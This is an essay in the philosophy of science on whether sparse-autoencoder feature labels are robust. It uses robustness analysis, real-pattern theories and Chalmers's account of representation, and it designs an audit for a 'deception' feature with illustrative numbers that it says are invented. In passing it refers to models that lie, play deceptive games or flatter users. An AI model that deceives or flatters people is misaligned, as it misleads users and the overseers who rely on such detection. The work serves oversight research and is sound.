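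Some defenders of mechanisms reply that mechanisms exist whether or not anyone describes them, and that experiments reveal their parts. Craver can accept that experiments show which parts affect which results, but experiments do not show which result a classification should explain. Other philosophers would drop mechanisms from the definition and require only that the properties reliably occur together. That avoids having to decide where a mechanism ends, but someone still has to decide which properties to include and how reliably they must occur together.

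Craver's argument still allows some boundaries to be better than others, because once researchers have chosen what to explain, the evidence can show that a proposed split is wrong. In *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?*, Kendler, Zachar and Craver (2011) later defend a view of disorders as clusters of properties that mechanisms hold together. They reject both the idea that each disorder has an essence and the idea that disorders are only social constructions.

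### From cell types to feature labels

Researchers could show a feature label's level of detail, as they do for cell labels, by naming the dictionary and version it comes from. They could also follow Gouwens and colleagues and keep only the splits that several kinds of measurement support, even if a wider dictionary produces finer ones. For a feature, these measurements could include the text that activates it and its effect on the model's output. They are less independent than Patch-seq measurements, however, because the feature's encoder and decoder come from the same training run, while a neuron's electrical activity and RNA do not depend on any clustering method.

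Cells also have a big advantage over features because they are separate objects before anyone clusters them. If a researcher raises the clustering resolution, a neuron may move into a narrower group but remains the same neuron. Training a wider SAE, however, produces new features. The activation vectors stay the same, but they don't correspond closely to cells, because each vector usually activates many features at once, while a cell belongs to one cluster at each level.

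The nested levels of a cell atlas also prevent anything like absorption. Every cell in a cluster belongs to the subclass above it, so defining a narrow type never removes cells from the broad one, whereas the "starts with S" feature failed to activate on the word "short". Neuroscientists who disagree about a split can measure another property of the same cells, but researchers with different dictionaries share only the model and its activation vectors.

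## Testing whether a label survives a change of method

Biologists trust a cell type more when different measurements of the same cells agree on it. Researchers can similarly trust a feature label more if the feature reappears when they change how they look for it. Philosophers of science call this robustness analysis, and their arguments about it help researchers judge how strongly agreement between SAEs supports a label.

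### Agreement between simplified models

Every population model that biologists can solve leaves something out, so its results may come from the simplifications. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, compares such models with a map. Readers know that distances on a map correspond to real distances, that the colours are arbitrary, and that a microscope would show only paper fibres. In a mathematical model, it is harder to tell which features represent the world and which belong only to the model. Levins therefore studies a problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share one biological assumption. If the models agree, he calls the result a "robust theorem".

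Three of Levins's models agree, for example, that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a broad range of conditions. A more fragile claim is that populations able to grow faster end up smaller on average. It follows from the standard growth equation

dx/dt = r x (K − x) / K

where x is the population's size, r is its growth rate and K is a limit that depends on the environment. A model with many species and no such limit gives the same result. But Levins traces both results to one side effect: a high r also makes an oversized population crash faster, which nobody meant r to describe. Adding a constant rate of loss p to predators can reverse the result, because the population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r.

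*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) extends the idea to instruments, experiments and the senses. We believe a table is real partly because we see and feel its edges in the same place. Wimsatt's procedure has four steps: collect independent ways of reaching a result, find what stays the same across them, work out the conditions under which it does, and explain the failures. If each of m independent ways fails with probability p, all of them fail with probability pᵐ. With five ways and p = 20%, that is about 0.03%.

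This calculation depends on independence. Suppose all five ways also rely on one assumption, which is false with probability q. The probability of failure is then

q + (1 − q) pᵐ

With q = 5%, it stays above 5% no matter how many ways we add. Wimsatt uses the term "illusory robustness" for agreement between methods that are wrongly presumed to be independent.

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, describes what a careful analysis delivers, using a model of prey V and predators P:

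dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, a is the rate of capture, and b is the rate at which captured prey become new predators. The average ratio of predators to prey is rb/m. A pesticide that kills both lowers r and raises m, so the ratio falls, which favours the prey. Adding a limit K to the prey population stops the model from oscillating endlessly, but the pesticide still lowers the ratio, which is now r(abK − m)/(aKm). Weisberg then looks for the structure that produces this result in every model, and concludes that, other things being equal, the pesticide will favour the prey wherever that structure exists.

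### Orzack and Sober's objection

In a 1993 critique of Levins, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober argued that agreement among models is not evidence of truth in the cases where scientists would want to use it. If scientists know that at least one model is true, a result that follows from all of them must be true. But if all the models are false, or nobody knows whether any is true, the agreement may only reflect a shared assumption. Orzack and Sober also objected that comparing models involves no new data, so it can't confirm anything about the world.

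Levins replied that biologists use observations twice, when they choose the core of the models and when they test the predictions. Weisberg accepts that the objection holds for arbitrary sets of models, and says robustness analysis identifies conditional claims without confirming them. Confidence in those claims comes from the earlier success of the same mathematics in describing populations. Lehtinen (2016), in *Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness*, agrees with Orzack and Sober about direct evidence, but points out that real models have many other results, and that evidence for those may indirectly support the robust result.

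Each SAE is fitted to a model's activation vectors, so the complaint about missing data doesn't apply to SAEs, but the complaint about shared assumptions does. Most of the SAEs in the experiments above are trained to rebuild each vector from a few directions, and absorbing the same exceptions helps all of them do this. Thirty runs could therefore all produce a "starts with S" feature that doesn't activate on "short". Such agreement supports a conditional like Weisberg's: if the model's properties are arranged as these SAEs assume, this feature will appear. Other evidence is needed to show that the properties are arranged that way.

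### Stability under intervention

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, describes a different kind of stability, called invariance. A relation is invariant if it continues to hold when someone intervenes on the supposed cause, and Woodward argues that only invariant relations explain. A barometer falls before a storm, but the relation isn't invariant, because moving the needle by hand doesn't bring a storm. An ideal intervention on X changes Y only through X and is not correlated with Y's other causes. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" remains true whatever the weather, but it isn't invariant in this sense, because putting another coin in the pocket doesn't turn it into a dime.

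A "deception" feature might fire on every lie, in every dictionary, and still play no part in producing the lies, just as a barometer predicts storms without causing them. Retraining the SAE with a new seed can't reveal this, because it doesn't change the language model. Woodward (2006), in *Some varieties of robustness*, warns against using the arguments for one notion of robustness to support another. Agreement between seeds therefore can't replace intervening on the feature to test whether it affects what the model does.

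Interventions on features often fall short of Woodward's conditions. For instance, some paired features in GPT-2 partly cancel each other, so switching one off does damage by a route other than the property in the label. Even a real effect may be fragile. The post *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation* treats invariance as one way causal relations can differ, so an effect found with one kind of prompt needs testing on others.

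### One seed for every Gemma Scope dictionary

One interpretability result is probably less robust than it looked. In *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024), Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov used the Hungarian algorithm to match features between *Gemma Scope* SAEs on neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Their positive results suggested that features keep their identity from one layer to the next. But all the SAEs had the same seed, and Paulo and Belrose concluded that the results probably depend on the shared seed.

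A shared seed could inflate the match because feature 500 starts as the same random vector in both dictionaries. Neighbouring layers of the residual stream share much of their content, so the two copies may still be similar after training. Two SAEs with different seeds could represent the same content with different directions, as they often do even when trained on the same layer.

Paulo and Belrose did not repeat the layer comparison with new seeds, so the size of the effect is unknown. Retraining one of the two SAEs from a different seed would measure it. A quicker check is to count how many matched features have the same index in both dictionaries. If the indices were unrelated, we would expect about one such pair in the whole dictionary, whatever its width. Many more would suggest that the shared seed contributed to the matches, although the matched features could still be correct.

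### What each architecture assumes

Changing the seed does not change the assumptions built into an SAE's architecture. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al., 2025) shows that each type of SAE is built on an assumption about the geometry of concepts. For ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, the assumption is that concepts are linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can divide the inputs with a concept from those without it. For TopK SAEs, it is that concepts differ in angle and all need the same number of dimensions. An SAE may entirely miss concepts that do not fit its assumptions.

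Suppose two concepts lie along the same direction, one at length 1 and the other at length 5. A JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 3 fires only on the second. A TopK SAE without biases can't separate them, because multiplying an activation vector by 5 multiplies every score by 5 and leaves the same k features on top. TopK also allows k features for every token, however many dimensions the concepts present need.

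A label found in both a JumpReLU and a TopK dictionary has passed a harder test than one found in two TopK dictionaries. A label found in only one type might still be correct. Following Wimsatt's fourth step, researchers then have to find out whether the concept violates the other type's assumptions.

Both of these architectures still treat concepts as directions. Bhalla and colleagues contrast this with methods that treat concepts as points and rebuild each vector as a weighted average of a few landmarks. An SAE that can rebuild a vector can also rebuild the same vector at twice the length, whereas a weighted average of landmarks always stays inside a bounded region. Testing a label with a point-based method would vary an assumption that all ordinary SAEs share.

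### Three meanings of "same feature"

Before asking whether a feature survives, we need a rule for recognizing it in another dictionary. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues define three measures of similarity. Let feature j have a decoder direction d_j of length 1 and strength h_j on a given input, and let e_j be the change in the model's output when someone removes the feature's contribution. With E for the average over inputs, the measures are

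decoder similarity = d_j · d_k

activation similarity = E[h_j h_k] / √(E[h_j²] E[h_k²])

causal similarity = E[e_j · e_k] / √(E‖e_j‖² E‖e_k‖²)

They compare where two features point, when they fire and what they do. Each equals 1 for identical features.

The first two measures can disagree completely, even when the reconstruction is perfect. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this with two small examples. In one, every activation vector is zg, where g is a fixed direction and z is a varying strength. Two features point along g, but one fires when z is at most 2 and the other when z is above 2. Their decoder similarity is 1, but they never fire together, so their activation similarity is 0. In the other, every activation vector is z(g₁ + g₂), with g₁ and g₂ at right angles. One feature points along g₁ and the other along g₂, and both always fire with strength z, so their decoder similarity is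 0 and their activation similarity is 1.

The causal measure can disagree with the decoder measure too. For example, the directions u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v, scaled to length 1, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, have a decoder similarity of 0.98, far above the usual threshold of 0.7. But if the later layers respond linearly to v and not at all to u, the two features push the output in opposite directions. In such a linear case, causal similarity can't exceed activation similarity, so two features that never fire together have a causal similarity of 0 even if they have exactly the same effect when they fire.

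Activation similarity also has a weakness, because it can be high for unrelated features that both fire often. If two unrelated features each fire at strength 1 on a random 80% of tokens, their similarity is 0.8. Their correlation would be 0, because correlation subtracts each feature's average first.

Lee and colleagues report a case in which features for the same category point in different directions. They trained separate SAEs on the image vectors and the text vectors of models that place both in one space. For each of 65 object categories, they chose the image feature and the text feature that best picked out the category. The average cosine similarity between the two was about 0.49, so a rule requiring a similarity of 0.7 would reject many pairs that deserve the same label. Images and captions differ more than two samples of text do, and the gap was smaller between two SAEs trained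 on the same kind of input.

### Splits and absorption in a transport plan

One-to-one matching works badly when a feature splits. Suvorikova and colleagues instead use optimal transport, which moves a set of weights from one arrangement to another with the smallest total penalty. Each feature's weight is its average squared strength, as a share of the dictionary's total. The method spreads this weight over features in the other dictionary, and the penalty is larger for moving weight between features that rarely fire together. In the experiments, the optimization also includes a term that favours spreading the weight more evenly.

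Suppose a single base64 feature splits into three parts that carry 50%, 30% and 20% of its weight and never overlap. The activation similarity between the original and each part is the square root of that part's share, or 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45. A 0.7 threshold would keep only the first part. The transport plan matches the original to all three parts in proportion to their shares, so it accounts for the whole feature.

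In the earlier absorption example, the parent property occurs on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, always with the parent. The complete parent feature and the parent feature with the gap have an activation similarity of √0.8 ≈ 0.89, which looks like a good match. But the idealized plan sends only 80% of the complete feature's weight to its counterpart and the other 20% to the absorbing feature. A researcher who follows the weight therefore finds the absorbing feature, labelled "short", without having to guess the word.

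These results assume that the few features involved are compared in isolation, but in a full dictionary, thousands of features compete for the same weight. Suvorikova and colleagues give an example from two runs on TinyStories-1M, a very small model trained on children's stories. One feature in each run has "mom", "dad" and "my" among its top tokens. The plan sends 98.75% of the first feature's weight to the second, but this makes up only 54.76% of the second feature's weight. The second feature covers almost everything the first does and much more, though a labeller would probably give both the same name.

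The plan also depends on the text. When stories about families were compared with stories about animals, 91 of 120 tests detected a change in the shares, although the dictionaries were the same. In larger models, the least active features had about 10% of the total weight but accounted for 28% to 40% of the disagreement between seeds. Suvorikova and colleagues add that a large transported share does not prove that two features mean the same thing or affect the output equally.

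### A test for the label "deception"

An auditor could combine these ideas to test a feature labelled "deception" in a TopK dictionary with 65,000 features, trained on chat. The auditor first collects known cases: lies of several kinds, honest answers to the same questions, and passages about deception in which the model does not lie. The auditor fixes the matching rule and the pass marks in advance, then uses half the cases to choose features and the other half to score them.

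The next step is to train dictionaries with two other widths, two other sparsities, three other architectures and one other training text, changing one setting at a time. Counting the original, this gives nine configurations. Three seeds for each make 27 runs, compared with 216 for every combination. Every run needs its own seed, even if it also changes another setting, to avoid repeating the *Gemma Scope* problem. Changing one setting at a time can miss joint effects, such as a general feature that returns only when both width and the number of active features increase, so a few runs should change two settings together.

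In each new dictionary, the auditor looks for a counterpart by comparing features' directions, activations and effects, and uses a transport plan to find groups of features. A search this large will turn up coincidences. If 65,000 features had no relation to lying, about 3,250 of them would pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) limits false discoveries by using knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that imitate their correlations with one another but carry no extra information about the concept. A feature counts only if it predicts the concept better than its copy by a margin large enough to keep the expected share of false discoveries below a chosen level. For positive or negative sentiment in film reviews, 129 of 512 features in Pythia-70M passed at a level of 10%. The study covered only the most active features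 of one small model, and the guarantee relies on an approximation to how features are distributed. A feature that passes is related to sentiment in the data, but the method doesn't show that the model uses it.

A linear probe then provides a comparison that doesn't rely on an SAE. It is trained without a sparsity penalty, so absorption can't create exceptions in it. The auditor should train it on some kinds of lie and test it on the others. The probe is only partly independent of the SAE, because it also assumes a single direction and is affected by any flaws in the examples.

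In the last step, the auditor suppresses the feature while the model answers new prompts, then measures how often the model lies and whether its text remains coherent. The auditor also suppresses random features of similar strength to estimate how much damage to expect from any such change. If the label names one property, suppressing the feature's counterparts from other dictionaries should have similar effects.

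### Three possible results

No one has published a test of this kind for a deception feature. The following numbers are invented to show how the results could differ. They assume a model that lies in 60% of its answers without intervention.

| Measurement | Survives everything | Survives as a group | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other runs with a one-to-one match | 25 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 2 of 26 |
| Recall of the feature alone | 95% | 20% | 20% |
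| Recall of the best group | 95% | 90% | 25% |
| False alarms | 1% | 1% alone, 5% for the group | 1% |
| Lies after suppression | 15% | 55% alone, 20% for the group | 59% |

A label that passes every test supports all three claims an auditor might make. The feature detects lies well in nearly every dictionary, and suppressing it changes the labelled behaviour, which is good evidence that the model has a property close to deception. With these error rates, the auditor can infer a lie when the feature fires and honesty when it doesn't, at least for the kinds of lie in the test. The best feature in the *Among Us* experiments, labelled as promoting honesty, would not pass every test, because steering with it did not change how impostors played.

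In the second column, the label belongs to a group of features. Suppose there are five, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the false alarms are independent, at least one feature fires on about 5% of honest answers. Starting from even odds, the probability of a lie is then about 95% when any feature fires and about 10% when none does. Knowing only that the original feature did not fire would hardly lower the probability from 50%. The auditor can say that the model encodes something the group covers, and can use the whole group to infer whether it is present, but has no evidence that "deception" is one unit in the model.

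Sometimes no group of features is stable either, because each run covers the same subspace with different directions. The auditor then has to compare the overlap between runs with the overlap expected by chance. In a 2,000-dimensional activation space, a 20-dimensional subspace contains on average 1% of a random direction's squared length, so an overlap of 50% would be far above chance. A high overlap supports only the claim that the model represents something in that subspace. Which individual features fire depends on the run, so to infer whether the concept is present in an input, the auditor would have to train a classifier on the subspace and measure its errors.

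A label that fails this test doesn't support the claim that the model has the property. The auditor may still be able to use the feature to infer that deception is present, because its low false-alarm rate makes its firing good evidence of a lie, as long as new inputs resemble the test cases. This holds whether or not the feature exists in any other dictionary. At a recall of 20%, though, the absence of firing is only weak evidence that the model isn't lying. Wimsatt warns that when there is only one way to determine a quantity, nobody can test claims about it independently.

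A label's failure is also weak evidence that the model lacks the property. Wimsatt describes how scientists combined many spacecraft images of Mars to average out random noise. This also removed the moon Deimos, which was never in the same place twice. The scientists knew Deimos was there, so they adjusted the program until it reappeared. A feature for a rare kind of lie could similarly disappear when dictionaries are compared, since rare features recur least often. A probe that detects kinds of lie missing from its training examples would suggest that the dictionaries have such a gap.

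## What a label that depends on dictionary settings can refer to

Many labels would fail at least part of such a test, because their features appear at one width, sparsity or seed and not at another. A sceptic can turn this into a general argument:

1. Whether a dictionary has a feature with a given label depends on settings that a researcher chose.
2. What the model represents does not depend on those settings, because training an SAE leaves the model unchanged.
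3. Therefore, the label does not report what the model represents.

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, states a similar principle for science in general: "A conventional threshold cannot serve as a guide to ontology." We can't say, for example, that only patterns with less than 10% noise correspond to something in the world, because we chose the 10% cutoff ourselves.

Both of the sceptic's premises are true of many labels. But the conclusion also requires that a report depend only on what the reported fact depends on, which is false of maps. A village that appears on a map at 1:50,000 is missing from one at 1:1,000,000, though it exists whichever scale the cartographer chooses.

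### Settings that select and settings that create

A map's scale selects which facts the map shows. Other settings create the pattern they seem to show. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, starts with a picture in which black dots gradually thin out on either side of several vertical bands. A program then repeatedly picks three neighbouring dots in a column and gives all three the colour of the majority. If each dot is black with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is black with probability

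3p² − 2p³

A column that is 70% black becomes about 78% black after one round and 88% after two, while a column that is 30% black falls to 22% and then 12%. This produces a row of bars with sharp edges, although the process that placed the dots had no edges.

A dictionary's width can determine which existing distinctions it shows, as a map's scale determines which details appear. Letters and digits in base64 differ in what follows them, whether or not a dictionary is wide enough to have a feature for each. Peng and colleagues found that wider dictionaries kept a similar number of broad features and added many narrow ones. By contrast, increasing the number of clusters in k-means, a standard method that sorts inputs into a chosen number of clusters, only made the clusters smaller.

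But settings can also create features. The 1,000-feature dictionary had a lower loss on two random clouds, but it drew distinctions that the data did not contain. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, lowering the L0 from 2 to 1.8 was enough to mix separate properties.

We therefore have to judge the sceptic's argument separately for each label. If the labelled difference also shows up without the dictionary, in a probe or in the model's next-word predictions, the setting probably selected a difference that already existed. If the same training procedure finds similar differences in data known to lack them, the setting may have created it.

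The seed corresponds to nothing in the model, but it can affect which of the model's concepts a dictionary includes. If a dictionary has room for only some rare concepts, it may include different ones in each run. A label found in one run out of ten could therefore name a real but rare concept or an arbitrary axis in a rotated subspace. More runs won't show which it is, but testing whether the model uses that direction might.

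### Atoms that good dictionaries find

Under the atomic theory, a label refers to one of the model's basic units, unless poor dictionary settings have produced a mixture of units. In that case, the label refers to no single unit.

The main argument for this view is that an efficient description leaves little freedom. Peng and colleagues compare dictionaries with human languages. Linguists have listed concepts, such as "river", "red" and "to drink", that essentially every language has a word for, even though speakers live in different surroundings. The comparison is suggestive, but people also share bodies and senses, which could explain the overlap without pressure towards efficient description.

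The uniqueness theorem shows only that if atoms of the required kind exist, an efficient dictionary must find them. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that one could read such a strong conclusion as evidence against its starting assumption. Even within the theory, atoms that form a hierarchy don't have unique directions. If the parent has direction p and strength s, and the child has direction c and strength t, then for any λ ≥ 0

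s·p + t·c = (s + λt)·p + t·(c − λp)

Both sides use two features, and these fire on exactly the same inputs. The theory therefore determines when the "short" feature fires but not its direction. This matters for steering because adding c − λp to an activation vector strengthens "short" but also weakens "starts with S".

Continuous concepts are another difficulty, since a curve has no obvious basic units. Peng and colleagues reply that atoms with correlated strengths can produce curved shapes by themselves. They found small sets of features that traced such curves for dates and colours. The colour features also responded to colours in ordinary text and images. These findings show that atoms and curves are compatible, but they don't establish that the model builds its curves from atoms.

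There may also be no lowest level of atomic features. *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (Brill, 2024) models possible inputs as points on a grid and links neighbouring points if the same behaviour, such as writing Python or composing poetry, handles both. When there are just enough links for one giant cluster to form, clusters contain subclusters, which contain further subclusters, down to the resolution of the data. Brill suggests treating the resulting features as a tree rather than a set. On this view, splitting reveals real structure, but a wider dictionary trained on a larger model could always find more of it.

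The picture rests on a simplified model of data and agrees with SAE results only qualitatively. Brill also notes that each model learns a finite number of features, so someone who believes in atomic features can argue that every model has a bottom level even if the world does not.

### Patterns that are real at a level of detail

If features form a tree, "base64" and "digits in base64" can both be correct, as long as each label is given with its level in the tree. Dennett developed a view of this kind to explain in what sense beliefs are real. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract but useful in science. He contrasts these with the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but has no use.

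In Dennett's account, a pattern in some data is real if it allows a description shorter than a dot-by-dot copy, whether or not anyone has found that description. His example is a picture of 900 dots in alternating black and white bars. Copying it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If noise flips a random 25% of the dots, an ideal code for the exceptions takes about

900 × (−0.25 log₂ 0.25 − 0.75 log₂ 0.75) ≈ 730 bits

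Describing the picture with bars still saves about 170 bits, minus the few needed to describe the bars themselves. If noise flips 50% of the dots, the saving is zero and the pattern is gone, even though the same program drew the picture.

This test rules out the useless dictionary that Gao and colleagues warned about, which has one direction per vector and so merely names the vectors. Dennett considers a similar trick, which is to give each picture a name and transmit only the name. This saves nothing if every possible picture needs a name, because each name then takes 900 bits.

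More than one pattern can pass the test on the same data. Dennett imagines two people who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones calls noise and uses a more complicated pattern with fewer errors. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no need to say that either is wrong. A single base64 feature and its three narrower replacements could be related in the same way.

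On this view, labels do depend on settings, as the sceptic says, but we can include the settings in the claim. "An SAE with 512 features, trained in this way, learns one feature for base64" is a fact about the model, even if someone else prefers a different width. As with mechanisms in Craver's account, which level is worth using depends partly on what we want to explain.

Dennett's tolerance is harder to accept when two patterns lead to different predictions about something important. In another of his examples, Brown and Jones predict the behaviour of a woman called Ella, and only Brown predicts that she will kill herself. If she does, Jones may treat the failure as noise, as Brown does with smaller mistakes, and there may be no deeper fact about which of them described her real beliefs.

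An auditor could face the same situation with two dictionaries, only one of which has an active "deception" feature. However, the auditor can score both on known lies. Dennett also allows that an interpretation can be plainly wrong, for example when its defenders need ever more far-fetched excuses.

James Ladyman and Don Ross set a stricter standard in a 2007 book. As McAllister reports it, a real pattern must support predictions about unobserved cases, and no other real pattern can make the same predictions with less computation. A "blue square" feature would fail this standard if separate features for colour and shape could make the same predictions with less computation.

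Ladyman also stresses in *Patterns All The Way Up* that the relations between levels are systematic. Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas, holds approximately when the gas has many particles and the volume changes slowly. The law fails for a few particles in a huge space, but physicists know why and can use another theory. We can similarly explain why a base64 feature splits into features for letters and digits, but explaining an absorbed "starts with S" feature requires knowing which words happened to get their own features.

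Like Wimsatt, Ladyman looks for agreement between different kinds of measurement. For example, physicists identified cosmic rays as charged particles because the Earth's magnetic field affects their intensity. Gliders, the moving shapes in a simple grid simulation called the Game of Life, show up only in the pattern of cells, so Ladyman considers them a misleading model for real science. A feature known only from its activations also lacks support from a second kind of measurement.

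McAllister argues that no standard of this kind can work. Any dataset E is the sum of any pattern A we like and a remainder:

E = A + R_A

Measurements of sea level, for instance, contain a bulge of about 20 kilometres at the equator, differences of about 150 metres between regions, and a difference of 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal. Each has its own causes, and each is noise to someone studying another. McAllister concludes that every pattern is evidence of some structure in the world. The same would apply to activation vectors, because for any direction d of length 1

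x = (d·x)d + [x − (d·x)d]

If that is enough to make a pattern real, a random direction is as real as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, so calling a feature real gives no reason to prefer it to a random direction.

McAllister also rejects successful prediction as a criterion, because a pattern that fits new data badly is still present in that data, with more noise. But an auditor needs to know how much noise there is. How far a pattern beats chance on new data doesn't depend on how many errors we choose to tolerate. So an auditor can still use Dennett's view to rank labels by the evidence for them, even if McAllister is right that no natural line divides real patterns from the rest.

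### Subspaces with a conventional basis

The sceptic's conclusion could be true of single labels but not of larger structures. Dennett quotes the philosopher Donald Davidson, who compares rival interpretations of a person to temperature scales. Air at 32° Fahrenheit is also at 0° Celsius, but that doesn't make temperature unreal. Similarly, when two dictionaries cover the same subspace with rotated axes, a fixed formula converts the coordinates of one into those of the other.

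Suppose one dictionary has features along the axes e₁ and e₂ of a plane, and another has features along the same axes rotated by 45°. The vector (e₁ + e₂)/√2 activates two features in the first dictionary and one in the second. Whether the input contains one concept or two then depends on the dictionary, just as −5 °C is below zero in Celsius but above zero in Fahrenheit. The vector's position in the plane is the same whichever axes are used. This is the best argument for treating the seed-dependent features of GPT-2 as parts of a shared subspace.

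However, the axes are conventional only if the model treats all directions in the subspace alike. Suppose that a neuron in a later layer computes

ReLU(e₁·x − 0.9)

for vectors x of length 1 in this plane. It responds only to vectors within about 26° of e₁, so a label attached to an axis 45° away doesn't match anything the neuron detects. The direction that largely controls refusal in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat is a real case in which one direction matters more than others. A defender of subspaces can accept such cases and claim that the basis is conventional only where nothing later in the model singles out a direction.

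Dennett thinks Davidson's comparison fails for a different reason. Rival interpretations may lead to different predictions about what a person will do next, whereas Fahrenheit and Celsius never conflict. Two dictionaries can also conflict in this sense if they leave different parts of the activation vector in their reconstruction errors, and then no rotation converts one into the other.

A large enough subspace will always seem stable, because all activation vectors lie in the full activation space. GPT-2's unstable features spread over more than half of its dimensions, so a label for the subspace they occupy would exclude little. Choosing a smaller subspace requires a cut-off, so McAllister's objection to conventional thresholds applies again.

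### Labels as tools

Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activation space, not as a list of the features a model truly uses. Leask and colleagues similarly advise researchers to choose a width that suits their task. People who take this view can accept the sceptic's whole argument, because they never claimed that a label describes what the model represents.

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) explains why unreliable features can still be useful. It distinguishes acting on a known concept, as in detection and steering, from discovering a concept that nobody had specified. In its main example, researchers have news headlines and a record of how much attention each received. They train an SAE on vectors that represent the headlines, select the features that best predict attention, and have a language model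 label them. Each label suggests a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests get more attention.

To test a hypothesis, the researchers mark every headline for the concept directly, without using the activations. The label then refers to a concept in the text, and the feature only serves to bring that concept to their attention. A feature that misses half the headlines about protests can therefore still lead to a correct finding, whether or not another seed would have produced the same feature. The same misses would make the feature a worse detector.

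This works only if someone can recognize the concept without the feature. A reader can tell whether a headline is about a protest, but can't tell from an answer alone whether the model meant to mislead.

A tool's success also needs an explanation. Dennett points out that sailors off the coast of Maine do better with an up-to-date nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas because the chart represents the coast accurately. Peng, Movva and colleagues describe a study by Lindsey and colleagues in which a language model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active, and the line ended with "rabbit". Further interventions confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme.

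It is reasonable to see the labels as tools that suggested the idea of planning, which the interventions then supported. But the interventions also made "rabbit" part of a claim about the model. The choice of level mattered too. Peng, Movva and colleagues note that if the feature had fired on all animals, it would have been hard to tell planning from improvisation.

### What representation requires beyond a stable pattern

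Even if a feature appears under every dictionary setting and corresponds to a real pattern, it may not represent what its label names. Smoke, for example, is a stable sign of fire, but it isn't anyone's representation of fire.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes two principles philosophers use to explain what a state represents. Under the information principle, a state represents something if it correlates with that thing in the relevant conditions, perhaps those in which the system learned. Under the use principle, a state represents something if it drives later processing and behaviour directed at that thing. Top-activating passages provide the kind of evidence the information principle requires, and interventions provide the kind the use principle requires. According to Chalmers, the information principle works well for perception but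 less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and the use principle often doesn't determine what a state represents, so theories increasingly draw on both.

Chalmers reports that Harding adds a third condition, that the system must be able to misrepresent. Chalmers regards this as a test that any theory of representation should pass, not as something that determines what a state represents.

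Suppose a feature labeled "deception" also fires on descriptions of magic tricks. It may represent deception and misfire on magic tricks, or it may represent a broader category, such as creating false impressions, and fire correctly on both. If we always rewrite the label to fit whatever activates the feature, no activation can count as an error, so we need something besides activations, such as the feature's role in the model, to determine what it should respond to.

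An experiment that Chalmers describes shows what a real error could look like. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and used probes to read the state of the board from its activations. If someone alters the activations to indicate a white piece on a square that holds a black one, the network chooses moves that suit a white piece. It normally has information about the square and uses it, but after the change it gets the square wrong.

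A gap in a dictionary is an omission in the dictionary, not a misrepresentation by the model. For example, when feature 6510 doesn't fire on "short", the model still uses the S direction to spell the word.

### Topic, act and intention

Chalmers also distinguishes concepts from propositions and attitudes. "Kill" and "humans" are concepts, and a system in which both are active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A proposition combines concepts into something that can be true or false. An attitude is the system's relation to a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or supposing it. Chalmers suggests using less demanding counterparts of belief and desire, so that we can discuss a system's goals and its model of the world without first deciding whether it has a mind.

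A list of active features can leave out how concepts combine. If features for "deceive", "user" and "assistant" are all active, the list doesn't show who is deceiving whom. A dictionary can't solve this by having a feature for every proposition. With 1,000 names and 200 countries, there are 200,000 propositions about who lives where, but only 1,200 concepts. Chalmers cites Feng and colleagues, who used one set of probes to find the names and countries in a text and another to find which name went with which country.

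Some features may not correspond to concepts. Chalmers discusses a "sycophancy" feature of Claude 3 Sonnet, which is active when the model flatters the user. A person can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy, or even having the concept. The feature might therefore reflect a behavioural tendency, although flattery could also be an explicit goal of the model.

A feature labelled "deception" has at least four possible meanings, and an auditor can separate them with suitable test cases:

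| What the feature encodes | A true account of a famous fraud | Copying out a sentence the model knows is false | The model's own lie | Planning a lie, before telling it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The topic of deception | Fires | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| A belief that the current statement is false | Silent | Fires | Fires | Silent |
| The act of deceiving | Silent | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| The intention to deceive | Silent | Silent | Fires | Fires |

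These patterns are idealized, and the cases need careful handling. For example, a topic feature will also fire if the model writes "I will deceive them" while planning.

The dormant features in the Secret Agenda experiment seem to fit the first row. Comparing dictionaries trained with more seeds or widths would not have revealed this, because a topic feature can recur in every dictionary. Known lies alone are not enough to distinguish the other three rows. An auditor who wants to detect an intention to deceive also needs cases in which the model plans to mislead but has so far said only true things.
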